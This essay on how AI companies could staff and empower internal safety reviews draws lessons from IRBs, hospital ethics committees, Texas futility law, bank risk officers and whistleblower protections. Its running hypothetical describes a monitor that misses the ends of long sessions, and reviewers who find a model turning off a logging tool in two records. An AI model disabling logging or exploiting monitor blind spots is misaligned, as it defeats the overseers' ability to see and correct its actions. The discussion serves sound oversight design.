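Recusal, which seems the simplest remedy, can remove the person who understands the case. One of Klitzman's interviewees described a board whose cardiologist consulted for all the companies and so couldn't review their studies, which left the board without the right expertise. Another board benefited from hearing a conflicted member explain why his group's proposal, which seemed a little crazy, made sense, though the other members questioned him and still weren't persuaded. It is sensible to let a conflicted member answer questions and then leave before the others deliberate.

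Many boards let members decide for themselves whether they have a conflict, and a member who doesn't notice her own bias won't recuse herself. One board in GAO's sample checks its physicians against a public register of payments from drug and device companies. An AI company could similarly check who worked on a project before it assigns the review. But recusal works only if there is still a qualified reviewer without a conflict. If every qualified reviewer owns shares, the company has to change how it pays them or bring in outside reviewers.

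### Two AI cases

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves releases and also receives reports that the company has broken its scaling policy. Under the Modern Nuclear agreement, a health care company's compliance officer could not hold a similar combination of roles. Anthropic's arrangement has some merit, because the RSO presumably knows the policy better than almost anyone and can correct an accidental breach the same day. That helps if nobody knew that the monitor stopped early, but not if the engineer thinks the RSO was wrong to approve the release.

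Anthropic could keep the speed and remove most of the role conflict by letting the RSO fix the problem while someone else decides whether the company broke the policy. Staff can already choose a recipient outside the RSO's chain of command. If that person investigated by default, the engineer wouldn't have to figure out whether the RSO had a conflict before deciding where to send her report. The second executive would probably own shares too, so the board could ask an outsider to review a sample of closed cases.

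Before 2026, OpenAI's reporting channel ran through its legal team, which, as Transformer pointed out, would also have to respond on the company's behalf. Giving Compliance the central role eased that conflict, but AIWI found no assurance in the new policy that OpenAI won't claim legal privilege over discussions of a report.

Compliance still needs subject experts to judge a safety concern, and the people who know most about the monitor probably built it. They should explain how it works and why it stops where it does. Someone from a team with no part in the release should then write the assessment. Compliance should choose that person, because the testing team might pick a friend.

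An outside expert would have no shares to protect or colleagues to disappoint, but couldn't learn the system from scratch in the ten days before the release. OpenAI could prepare a few experts in advance by having them sign confidentiality agreements and learn how its monitoring works. If Compliance then hired them case by case, they would, much like a commercial IRB, have a client who could go elsewhere next time. The board's Safety and Security Committee could choose and pay them instead, so that they wouldn't lose the next case over a finding that annoyed the staff.

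## Who should do the reviewing?

An expert chosen and paid by the board is fairly free to criticize the company's monitoring, but she also has to understand how the monitor works and be available before the release. Hospitals have been making trade-offs between independence, relevant knowledge, and availability for decades.

### One consultant, a team or a committee

A hospital can give a request for ethics advice to a single consultant, a small team or a full committee.

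| | Speed | Breadth | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultant | Can often start the same day | One person's knowledge and values | Everyone knows who gave the advice, but nobody else has checked it |
| Small team | Usually a little slower | A few professions | Members can correct each other and still answer for the result |
| Full committee | May have to wait for a meeting | The widest range of professions, and sometimes an outsider | Many people share responsibility, so each may feel little of it |

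Committees are common in Germany. Göbert, von Blanckenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Utilization and Evaluation of Ethics Consultation Services in Neonatal Intensive Care*, surveyed the country's centers for high-risk births. Of the 74 pediatric departments that reported having an ethics service, 65 had a committee, 22 had a consultation service and four had regular ethics ward rounds or something similar. Some had more than one.

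*Das Tübinger Modell der „Ethikbeauftragten der Station“* (Ranisch, Riedel and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University Hospital in Tübingen combines the models. The hospital's ethics committee has 18 members, including doctors, nurses, chaplains and the commercial director. It meets four times a year, and more often if needed. If the four meetings are evenly spaced, a concern that comes up on a random day has only about an 11% chance of a scheduled meeting in the next ten days. So when someone asks for help with a case, trained members of a smaller group arrange a discussion on the ward at short notice. They handle about 30 requests a year, write up each discussion and report it to the committee, which can review the case afterwards.

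An AI company could do much the same. Two or three people would review the engineer's concern within days, and a larger committee would reread closed cases every quarter to see what the small team tends to miss. The company should also tell the reviewers how each case turned out, since the Tübingen moderators often learn this only informally.

### How much training is enough?

A national survey of American hospitals from 1999–2000 found that only 5% of the people doing ethics consultation had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. The results, published in 2007, alarmed many bioethicists. Patients and families were taking advice on difficult decisions from people who might have had little training in giving it, and few hospitals checked whether the advice was good.

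Bioethicists disagreed about the remedy. *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation* (Fox, 2016) describes several proposals, including giving consultants a written exam, reviewing their portfolios, having each hospital approve its own consultants, and accrediting the whole service. Fox, who led the original survey, thought the academics having this debate didn't know enough about ordinary hospitals. In one study of people on bioethics mailing lists, 70% had advanced training in medical ethics. Bioethicists who do consultations typically work in large teaching hospitals, while most American hospitals are small. A demanding certificate might therefore improve the services at large teaching hospitals, which needed it least.

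ASBH, the society behind the consultants' code of ethics, chose to certify individuals. Since 2018 it has awarded the title Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified to people who have a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of recent experience in healthcare ethics, and who pass a multiple-choice exam. The exam can test whether someone knows the main concepts and standards, but not how well she talks to a frightened family. There is still little evidence on whether certified consultants give better advice.

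Fox's worry about small hospitals seems justified, because someone whose hospital handles three consultations a year would need a lot of teaching or policy work to reach 400 hours. Money is also a problem. According to Relias Media's *Data Show Larger-Than-Expected Market for Ethics Consultation Training*, respondents at 19.1% of hospitals in a later survey by Fox and colleagues said their hospital would pay nothing for ethics consultation training in the next two years. The researchers estimated from the same survey that 62,000 people would benefit from basic training, more than twice the 27,000 who do consultations in a given year.

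An AI company that receives only a few serious safety concerns a year will have the same trouble keeping its reviewers in practice. Working through old cases every month, including some that the original reviewers got wrong, may help them more than a course.

### Ethicists who don't know the ward

A well-trained ethicist can still be the wrong person for a case. In neonatal intensive care units, doctors often can't predict how very premature babies will fare, and the babies can't express wishes. In 2020 Göbert and colleagues asked the doctors and nurses in charge of these units what they thought of ethics consultation. Respondents rated its usefulness at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But 54% of the pediatric department heads who had a service said their department rarely used it, and another 16% said their department never used it.

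Some of the obstacles are familiar, such as lack of time, hierarchy, and doctors who took a request for a consultation as criticism. But about a third of those who mentioned obstacles said that consultants lacked background in neonatology and had trouble understanding its problems, which the researchers hadn't expected. One respondent wrote that the hospital's committee "does not help with neonatal questions." That respondent's unit had instead worked out its own procedure with the obstetricians and with neonatologists from a university hospital.

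These results come from a minority of units, since response rates were between 24% and 38%. The researchers also didn't ask about the consultants' qualifications, so some units may have underrated them. But even an unfair impression matters if it stops people from calling the consultants. The researchers suggest training consultants in neonatology, or having an ethicist join the regular ward rounds to learn the specialty before a crisis.

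The unit that made its own arrangements also had a good idea, because neonatologists from another hospital know the work but don't answer to the same boss. The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be an engineer at a competitor, but the company is unlikely to let a competitor's engineer read its session records. It could instead try former employees, academics who build similar systems, or organizations that evaluate models for several companies.

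### What lay members add

A review needs more than expertise, which is why an American institutional review board (IRB) must include a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires only five members, and Klitzman notes in *Institutional Review Board Community Members* that an office of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has decided one person can fill both places. A board could therefore consist of four scientists employed by the institution and one outside nonscientist, such as a retired lawyer.

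If a board lacks expertise in some area, it can invite specialists to help. These specialists cannot vote under the Food and Drug Administration's version of the rule, as given in FindLaw's *IRB membership*.

How much a community member such as the retired lawyer contributes depends partly on the role the board gives her. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, found that community members were seldom the main reviewer of a study. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in those roles. When they had no assigned role, they played a markedly greater part and concentrated on what the consent form told people. That focus is useful, though boards already ask for changes to most consent forms. The community members seemed to offer a nonscientist's view more than the community's.

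Klitzman's interviews suggest that many boards don't know what they want from their community members. Some let them review whole studies, and others give them only the consent form. One board gave their opinions extra weight and would put off a decision if the consent form wasn't clear. Boards were also loose about who counted as an outsider. One "community member" had been the board's administrator and then managed the office of a research company whose studies the board reviewed.

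Klitzman cites an earlier survey of 32 nonscientist and unaffiliated members, in which 88% had at times felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists, and 78% wanted more education. This may not be inevitable, since *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* describes a study in which 28 nonscientists on NIH's own boards said they contributed actively and that the others listened.

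Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership*, reviewed 38 studies from around the world and found little evidence about which mix of members works best. Several described scientists dominating the discussion. One found that nonscientists on review boards saw themselves as lacking expertise, while members of community advisory boards saw themselves as experts on their own community. An AI company that puts a teacher on a safety committee should therefore tell her what she is there to judge, such as whether users would understand a warning. It should not expect her to find a bug in the monitor.

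### Insiders and outsiders

An engineer from a neighboring team knows where the raw records are and can tell when an explanation doesn't make sense. But she probably learned the job from the same people and owns shares in the same company, and she may have assumed for years that nothing interesting happens at the end of a long session. An outsider is freer to question that assumption, but may not know about it unless someone explains how the monitor works.

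*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses this dilemma at the level of a whole institution. It defines an ethics board as a group meant to promote ethical behavior in an organization. It discusses what the board's responsibilities should be, whether it should be part of the company, who should belong to it, how it should make decisions, and what resources it needs.

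An external board is more independent, and a contract can oblige the company to follow its decisions. But it may take longer to get information and to understand how the company works. An internal board has better contacts, but management can disband it, and its members have less protection if they recommend something unpopular. As a partial remedy, Schuett and colleagues describe having some board members sit in on project meetings and inviting staff to board meetings. They also argue that nobody should be able to remove a member over a substantive decision.

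The boards studied had between 7 and 22 members, and none of the external ones seemed to require full-time work. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an AI ethics board that officially met only twice a year and paid members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. In 2022, nine of the 11 members resigned after Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first. The members were independent enough to resign, but resigning is much less useful than reviewing a plan early enough to change it.

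Schuett and colleagues also suggest that an ethics board could be a contact point for whistleblowers. Staff might trust it more than they trust management, and it could take a case to the board of directors. This would work only if employees knew about the role and at least one ethics board member had relevant experience, and Schuett and colleagues warn that it "could easily make things worse." The ethics board seems less suited to assessing the engineer's concern itself, because part-time members might need days to learn how the monitor works. Other teams might also check their own work less carefully if they thought the board would catch their mistakes.

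### What the companies say about expert help

OpenAI has its Compliance team track each safety concern, coordinate with subject experts and help ensure that they consider it in time. This division of labor is sensible because Compliance can run the process without understanding the monitor. But OpenAI doesn't specify how many experts should look at a concern, what they should know, or whether their managers must free them from other work. An expert who has to fit the review around her own launch may not get to it before the engineer's release.

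Anthropic aims to have "credible, independent external parties" review its Risk Reports. Those reviewers could find a weakness like the one that concerns the engineer, but they assess the company's overall case for safety. She needs someone to look at one monitor this week. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, four companies said the people handling reports could bring in outside experts without anyone's approval, though the companies may not have any on call.

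Employees can also look for an expert themselves. Through AIWI's Third Opinion service, insiders can anonymously question independent technical experts whom they help to choose. They are supposed to do this without revealing confidential information, so the engineer could ask in general terms how much it matters if a monitor misses the end of a long session. The expert couldn't read the records, but the answer might help the engineer decide whether to raise the matter and how to explain it.

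### Sixty hours on the monitor

Suppose the engineer reports the gap ten days before the release, and the company wants an answer by the seventh day. It might staff the review like this:

| Person | Job | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer who never advised the testing team | Checks reviewers for conflicts, protects the engineer's name, keeps the review on schedule | 6 |
| Lead reviewer, who builds monitors for another product | Confirms the gap, reads 20 records, writes the assessment | 25 |
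| Safety researcher who studies how AI agents misbehave | Decides what to look for, reads 20 records | 15 |
| Outside expert who already knows the system | Draws the sample, reads 10 records, comments on the draft | 8 |
| Employee from outside engineering | Questions the draft | 3 |
| Engineer who built the monitor | Explains how it works, then leaves before the others deliberate | 3 |

The hours are illustrative and assume that someone can read the unmonitored part of a record in half an hour. The outside expert draws the sample at random from the raw records, so the testing team can't choose fifty that look good.

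Fifty records are enough to find a common problem but not a rare one. If 5% of the long sessions ended with something dangerous, the sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% did, the chance would be about 40%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 299 records, or roughly 150 hours of reading.

The reviewers don't have time to read everything, so the lead reviewer splits the unread parts into pieces short enough for the monitor and runs it on all of them. People then read whatever it flags, which will take extra hours if it flags a lot. The monitor may still miss something, especially if the danger is only visible across several pieces. The fifty records that people read in full give the reviewers some idea of how often the monitor misses something.

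The employee from outside engineering sees the draft on the sixth day. She can't check the sampling, but she might ask why the release file describes every session as "monitored" when nobody has read the ends of the longest ones. The others may have used the word for so long that they no longer notice it.

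## Should reviewers advise or decide?

By the seventh day, the people reviewing the monitor have read the fifty records. In two of them, the model turned off a logging tool near the end of a long session. The reviewers can't explain why and recommend delaying the release by two weeks to find out. The head of the release reads their assessment, disagrees, and wants to launch on the tenth day as planned.

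Whether the launch goes ahead now depends on how much power the company has given its reviewers.

### A scale of power

In 1984 the law professor John Robertson classified hospital ethics committees by whether doctors have to consult them and whether doctors have to follow their advice. Pope (2014), in *The Growing Power of Healthcare Ethics Committees Heightens Due Process Concerns*, reports that most American committees are still optional on both counts. But in New York, two practitioners who disagree about whether a patient can make decisions must take the dispute to the committee, though they needn't follow its recommendation. In Florida, doctors need a committee's approval to withdraw life support from a patient in a persistent vegetative state who has nobody to speak for them.

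An AI company has some useful options in between.

| Power | What reviewers can do | What happens if leaders disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | Answer when a team asks | The team goes ahead |
| Mandatory consultation | Examine every case of a certain kind | Leaders go ahead after hearing the advice |
| Advice that needs a written answer | Recommend, and receive a signed reply | Leaders go ahead, with their reasons on record |
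| Power to pause | Stop the work for a fixed time | Leaders wait, or appeal to someone senior to both sides |
| Veto | Refuse | The project stops unless the team changes it |

Mandatory consultation helps when the people in charge don't see a problem. *The wide variability in ethics consult mandates* argues that families in hospitals are otherwise at the mercy of the medical team, and that a mandatory consultation brings in people who have no part in the case.

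Requiring a written answer doesn't stop anyone from going ahead, but the head of the release would have to sign an explanation of why two unexplained incidents don't matter. She might find that harder than saying so in a meeting.

Giving reviewers the power to pause a release shifts the time pressure from them to the person in charge of the launch. If the launch is three days away and they can only advise, they have three days to change her mind, and any delay in the argument makes the launch more likely to go ahead. If they can pause the release, she has to produce the missing facts quickly.

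If teams decide for themselves which projects to submit, they can keep a risky one away from the reviewers. Giving reviewers a veto therefore works only if submission is compulsory.

### What advice achieved in intensive care

Two randomized trials in intensive care units (ICUs) tested what reviewers can achieve through advice alone.

Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* describes a trial that Schneiderman and colleagues published in 2003. Nurses identified patients whose treatment had caused, or was about to cause, a conflict of values, such as when a family wanted aggressive care that a doctor thought futile. A computer assigned each patient to usual care or to an offer of ethics consultation. The consultation went ahead only if the treating physician agreed, and the consultant could only suggest options.

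In *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013) tried intervening before anyone had recognized a conflict. At one San Francisco hospital, an ethicist joined the care of patients who had been in the ICU for five days and used a nine-step process to look for open or hidden disagreements. According to *Communication tools for end-of-life decision-making in the intensive care unit*, the ethicist assessed each patient's preferences, helped relatives make decisions, and followed the case until discharge.

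Both teams measured how long patients who eventually died had spent in treatment. In the table, the consultation group comes first in each pair.

| | Schneiderman and colleagues | Andereck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 551, in seven ICUs | 384, in one hospital |
| Who qualified | Patients with a present or imminent treatment conflict | Patients in the ICU for five days or more |
| Deaths before discharge | 173 and 156 | 56 and 52 |
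| Days in hospital, patients who died | 8.7 and 11.6 | 23 and 21 |
| Days in the ICU, patients who died | 6.4 and 7.9 | 11 and 11 |

In the first trial, consultation shortened hospital stays by about three days and time on a ventilator by 1.7 days among patients who died. In the second, it made no significant difference to length of stay, treatment or costs, and neither patients nor staff thought the care was better.

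The most likely explanation is that the consultants in the first trial had a dispute to settle. In San Francisco, many patients' families and doctors may have already agreed, leaving the ethicist little to change. Patients there had also been in the ICU for at least five days, so some decisions may already have been hard to reopen. But the second trial included only 108 deaths, against 329 in the first, so it could easily have missed a benefit of a day or two.

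In the first trial, only 76% of the patients assigned to the offer received a consultation, while 28% of the usual-care group got one anyway. This mixing would normally make a real effect look smaller. More seriously, the researchers compared only the patients who died. If consultation influenced who died, the two groups of deaths were no longer comparable. Mortality was 63% with the offer and 57.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with anything from a death rate 3 percentage points lower with the offer to one 13 points higher.

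Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, pooled 15 trials of consultations, family meetings and decision aids. They found a reduction in ICU stay among patients who died, which may be too small to matter in practice, and no significant effect on mortality. The pooled figure may overstate even this small reduction, because it leaves out the San Francisco trial's null result for length of stay. Wang and colleagues used that trial only in their analysis of mortality.

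Advice can probably help people resolve a disagreement they already have. This is encouraging for the engineer, whose reviewers have found something specific to argue about, but less so for a company that assigns an ethicist to every project and expects fewer bad decisions. However, neither trial compared advice with the power to decide. A short stay in intensive care is also a poor measure of whether a release is safe, and the main purpose of a routine release review is to find problems nobody has noticed.

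### The one-way veto

Of the three older arrangements, the institutional review board (IRB) has the clearest veto. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, the institution's officials can also reject a study, but they can't overrule the board's rejection, so a study in effect needs approval from both.

Requiring two approvals stops more dangerous projects, but also more sound ones. Suppose the board misses 20% of dangerous studies, the officials miss 50%, and their mistakes are independent. Then only 10% of dangerous studies get past both. But if each also wrongly refuses 5% of sound studies, nearly 10% of sound studies will be refused. The one-way rule accepts more mistaken refusals in exchange for fewer mistaken approvals. It makes sense where a mistaken approval could injure someone and a mistaken refusal mostly causes delay, though Schneider and other critics of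 IRBs would say that people can also die because research was delayed.

The two checks should be independent. If each side assumes the other has looked, as HHS and the review boards did with GAO's fake device, the second check adds only paperwork.

When the board refuses a study, it must give the researcher its reasons in writing and let her respond. She can revise the study and try again, but she can't appeal to a dean who wants the grant money. An AI company could copy all of these rules, including the ban on such appeals.

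IRBs can also suspend research they have approved. The federal rules on the eCFR website require institutions to have written procedures for promptly reporting a suspension to their own officials and to the head of the federal department or agency. Researchers need approval before changing an approved study, except when they must act to remove an apparent immediate hazard to the subjects. An AI company should make the same exception, so that an engineer who can repair a failing safeguard doesn't have to wait for a committee to meet.

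### An adviser that became a judge

Texas gave hospital ethics committees much more power in 1999. Under its Advance Directives Act, a doctor who considered life support inappropriate could ask the committee to settle a dispute with the patient's family. If the committee agreed with the doctor, the hospital had to continue treatment for ten days and help look for another hospital willing to take the patient. After that, the first hospital could stop treatment without the family's consent.

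The law didn't require hospitals to use the procedure, but doctors and hospitals that followed it gained immunity from lawsuits, prosecution and professional discipline, which was a strong reason to use it. A court could extend the ten days if the family showed that it could reasonably expect to find another provider, but the court couldn't review the committee's decision. In other states, according to Pope, doctors usually give in to families' demands even when they think the treatment is wrong.

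*Battle over futile care erupts in Texas* (O'Reilly, 2007) quotes both sides of the dispute over the law. A pediatric cardiologist felt obliged to stop treatment that could only cause more pain, while a disability rights organizer objected that a doctor could overrule both the patient and the person speaking for them. Critics also suspected that hospitals were considering the cost of intensive care, estimated at $10,000 a day. A committee of hospital employees could not easily dispel that suspicion.

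Hospitals seldom used their full power to withdraw treatment. *Procedural Due Process and Intramural Hospital Dispute Resolution Mechanisms* (Pope, 2016) describes data from 16 large hospitals, covering five years at 11 of them and two years at the rest. Of 974 disputes over futile treatment, 65 went through the legal process and 27 ended with the hospital withdrawing treatment. Another 22 patients died while receiving treatment and waiting for a transfer. In an earlier survey covering 1999 to 2004, hospitals withdrew treatment from 33 patients after the waiting period but continued it for 45 others, despite the committee's decision. Lunsford (2014), of the Texas Hospital Association, reported that hospitals in its surveys started the process only once in 2010 and 21 times in 2011.

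The committees sometimes disagreed with the doctors. In the first two years at Baylor University Medical Center in Dallas, ethics counseling settled 37 of 47 disputes, according to slides by Pope (2010). The committee formally reviewed the other ten, and in four of them it rejected the claim that treatment was inappropriate. In the other six, the family agreed to stop treatment or the patient died before the ten-day period ended.

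But the committee's power could affect a negotiation even when nobody used it. A family that knows the hospital can stop treatment in ten days may agree to stop sooner, either because the committee has persuaded them or because they see no point in fighting. The Baylor figures don't show which reason applied. In the year before the law, families agreed in 12 of 14 cases, and the other two patients died during the consultation, so the hospital often reached agreement without the threat.

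The main problem was that Texas had given a judge's power to a committee designed to give advice. An adviser can meet informally, hear whoever is available, and change her mind the next day, but people who are about to lose something want to know the case against them, answer it, and receive reasons from someone with no stake in the outcome. *Ethics Committees and Due Process* quotes the legal scholar Susan Wolf, who wrote that ethics committees in general were in "a due process wasteland." An analysis of a 2019 bill, prepared for the Texas Legislature, reported that some hospitals had told families they could attend the meeting but not speak. Pope concluded that the process was "far more efficient than it is fair," though he took no position on whether doctors should be able to stop treatment without consent.

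Courts became less willing to leave the decision to the hospital. *Court Ruling on Life Support Withdrawal Affects Ethics Committees* (2021) reports a ruling that let a family keep an infant on life support over the objections of the clinical team and the ethics committee.

Texas amended the law in 2023, when nearly everyone involved in end-of-life decisions was frustrated with it, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023). As the Texas Hospital Association's *House Bill 3162* (2023) explains, families now get seven days' notice of the meeting instead of 48 hours, and 25 days to arrange a transfer instead of ten. At the meeting, they can explain their wishes, answer the hospital's evidence, and bring a lawyer or an outside doctor. The committee may not judge the patient's quality of life. It must consider five listed factors, such as whether treatment would cause pain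 that outweighs its benefit, and give written reasons if it rules against the family. Both the family and the treating doctors must leave before the committee deliberates.

The committee still isn't independent of the hospital under the changes, but hospitals must now report on each use of the process within 180 days of notifying the family. This should produce the first consistent statewide data. The state's first annual report, Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025), covered only September to December 2023 and contained no cases. Hospitals still had time to file, so cases may have occurred in that period.

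An AI company that gives its safety advisers a veto should add three safeguards the same day, rather than take 24 years to require some of them, as Texas did. The testing team should see any objection and be able to answer it, the reviewers should write down their reasons, and the committee should include people whose careers don't depend on the launch.

### Risk officers at banks

Evidence from banks suggests that more powerful reviewers are associated with lower risk. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength of risk management at large American bank holding companies. The index included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher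 before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower extreme risk in the next.

The study doesn't prove that powerful risk officers made banks safer. A cautious board might both hire a strong risk officer and avoid bad loans, in which case the loans would have looked better whoever had the job. Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for lasting differences between banks, but that doesn't rule out a bank becoming more cautious and promoting its risk officer at the same time. Their index also measures the risk officer's standing more than formal authority, and a well-paid executive whom the board listens to may rarely need a veto.

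At Wells Fargo, the central reviewers lacked that standing. Under pressure to meet sales targets, employees of its retail bank opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, and the company dismissed about 5,300 people over roughly five years. In their 2017 *Sales Practices Investigation Report*, the independent directors found that the retail bank's risk staff answered mainly to its own leaders, and that the central risk and legal functions deferred heavily to the business divisions. The chief risk officer could try to persuade the head of the retail bank to act but had little authority over her staff.

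An internal investigator had already warned in a 2004 memo that employees felt they couldn't reach their targets honestly. The warning needed to reach someone who could change the targets, and a central risk department that deferred to the sales managers was unlikely to insist on a change. The directors had some interest in blaming managers for what the board didn't know, but their account of the reporting lines is specific, and the bank later brought more of its risk staff under central control.

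### What directors have to know

A board can't settle a disagreement it never hears about. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them important information. Directors can be personally liable if they make no such effort, or if they have a system and consciously ignore the information it provides. A Delaware court described the duty in the 1996 *Caremark* case, in which shareholders sued the directors of a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors and related violations. The court approved a modest settlement.

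Such claims are hard to win, because a shareholder has to show bad faith and not just poor judgment. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream company whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, yet the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors pointed to inspections and compliance with food regulations, but the court said these didn't amount to a system for the board to monitor safety. The court ruled only on whether the case could go ahead and didn't decide whether the allegations were true.

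Food safety was critical for a company that made only ice cream, and a court might well see model safety the same way at a company that sells little besides models. The duty gives directors a good reason to want serious disagreements in writing, though it doesn't oblige them to give reviewers a veto or even to take their advice. If the head of the release has to answer the reviewers in writing and send the board a copy, the directors will at least know that two people read the same fifty records and came to opposite conclusions.

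### Would people avoid a reviewer who can say no?

Teams tell a reviewer who only advises things that they might hide from one who can cancel a launch. If the head of testing knows that a safety reviewer has that power, she may ask fewer questions early on, describe the monitor more vaguely, or call a new model a minor update. Giving reviewers the power to decide could therefore mean that they learn about fewer problems.

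Giving reviewers a veto may not get more problems fixed if they then hear about fewer of them. Suppose 100 serious problems arise in a year. If advisers hear about 80 and persuade leaders to fix 60% of those, 48 get fixed. If reviewers with a veto hear about only 50 and get 95% of those fixed, the total is 47 or 48.

Evidence on avoidance is thin, and the Texas experience is ambiguous. Baylor had 14 futility disputes in the year before the law and 36 in the 16 months after it, nearly twice the rate. Some of the increase may have been chance or growing awareness of the service, but doctors also had a new reason to call, because the committee could now protect them. The families threatened by its power didn't decide whether to use it.

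At an AI company, giving reviewers a veto would probably affect the engineer and the testing team in opposite ways. The engineer might be more willing to speak, since many people stay silent because they expect nothing to change. The testing team might be less candid, because it would have more to lose. The company can reduce this problem by giving the team a separate adviser who takes no part in the decision, and by having software send the raw records to the reviewers automatically. It can also limit the veto to a short list of decisions, so that most conversations with a reviewer can't lead to one.

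### Matching the power to the decision

At OpenAI and Anthropic, leaders make the ordinary decision to release a model, although one of Anthropic's two decision-makers is also its safety officer. A company that wanted to give its reviewers more power could divide it up like this:

| Decision | Power for reviewers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How to design a test or a monitor | Advice on request | Plans are still easy to change, and the team should feel free to ask |
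| Whether a new model is ready | Mandatory consultation | The team may not know that it has a problem |
| Whether to accept a disputed risk or loosen a safety rule | Advice that needs a written answer, copied to the board | Informed people can disagree, but someone should own the choice |
| What to do when a safeguard may have failed | A pause of up to seven days | More facts could settle the question |
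| Whether to release a model that lacks a safeguard required for severe risks | Veto, with an appeal only to the board | The company has already decided that the safeguard is necessary |

The engineer's reviewers would first pause the release. If seven more days of work revealed why the model turned off the logging tool, the release could go ahead only a few days late. If it didn't, the head of the release could still launch, but she would have to answer the reviewers in writing, and the board would see her answer first. If the company's framework required monitoring of the whole session, the veto would apply instead.

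The company should let reviewers impose the first pause on their own but require the board's consent to renew it. Otherwise, reviewers could turn a pause into a veto by repeating it. They also need to be able to impose a pause without proving that the model is dangerous, since the purpose of the pause is to find out. If a week's delay costs $10 million and has a 2% chance of preventing $1 billion in damage, the expected benefit is $20 million, even though 49 out of 50 such pauses will look unnecessary afterwards.

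The case for giving reviewers a veto is stronger when a release is hard to undo. A company can withdraw a model within hours if the model runs on the company's own servers, though it can't undo harm already done. Once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), it can't take them back from people who have downloaded them.

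## What protects the person who raises a concern?

A seven-day pause will annoy people who planned a launch for the tenth day, and some of them will want to know which engineer raised the concern behind it. If they find out, the engineer may face retaliation.

The Dodd-Frank Act, an American finance law from 2010, bars employers from dismissing, demoting, suspending or harassing someone for reporting a suspected securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024). Such retaliation is easy to recognize, but other forms are less obvious. The engineer's manager could stop inviting her to design meetings, give her less computing power, or call her "difficult" in a performance review, and she would struggle to prove that any of this had to do with the monitor.

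The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The SEC Whistleblower Program Year in Review* cites an Ethics Resource Center survey in which 21% of employees who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation. That figure is more than a decade old and depends on employees judging their employer's motives correctly. Retaliation also tends to come quickly. In a survey described in the National Law Review's *Ethics Survey Underscores Challenges that Corporate Whistleblowers Face*, 72% of those who experienced retaliation said it happened within three weeks of their first report.

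OpenAI promises to check on people 30 to 45 days after it closes a case, but AIWI notes that this applies to cases of retaliation, discrimination and harassment. An engineer who reported a safety concern would apparently have to complain of retaliation before anyone checked on them. A company could instead check the duties and pay of everyone it knows has reported a concern, after three weeks and again after the next performance review.

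### Keeping her name out of it

Anonymity protects people well when it holds, because it is hard to punish someone you can't identify. But only four people open the raw records, and the engineer is easy to pick out if she recently asked how much text the monitor can take in. Reviewers can make guessing harder by requesting records from several teams, as they would in a routine audit, but this is only convincing if they also carry out routine audits.

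Anonymity can also weaken a later legal claim. A person who sues for retaliation generally has to show that the employer knew or suspected that she had reported something. If she never gave her name, her manager can say he didn't know she had made the report.

When someone reports a concern confidentially, the reviewers know who she is and promise not to tell others. This lets them question her properly and gives her proof that she spoke up. The promise gets harder to keep as the case goes on. GAO notes that people who report wrongdoing to federal agencies may reveal their identity if they serve as witnesses. Inside a company, the head of testing may guess who made the report as soon as a reviewer asks about the monitor. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy mentions asking for a reporter's consent before sharing identifying information only in the appendix for the European Union, so an employee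 in San Francisco can't tell whether she has the same protection.

### A promise in the handbook

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid retaliation in their policies. But most American employees work "at will," so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't prohibit. According to AIWI, employees can enforce rights under a company policy only if the company explicitly says they can and doesn't disclaim those rights in the employment contract. Technology companies' contracts usually disclaim them. OpenAI could therefore punish a manager for retaliating, and the engineer he pushed out could still have no claim under the policy.

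Anthropic describes internal reports about breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy as legally protected, but AIWI couldn't tell what legal basis Anthropic had in mind. The company could remove the doubt by writing the protection into its employment contracts, which would place very little burden on it unless somebody retaliated against a person who made a report.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Digital Realty*

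A statute may protect an employee who can't rely on company policy, but some statutes protect only people who report concerns outside the company.

Paul Somers, a vice president at the data center company Digital Realty Trust, said the company fired him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers. He hadn't reported them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled he couldn't sue under Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation rule, because the law defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. Until then, the SEC and most federal courts had believed the rule also protected people who reported only to their employer, according to Kohn, Petit and colleagues in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*.

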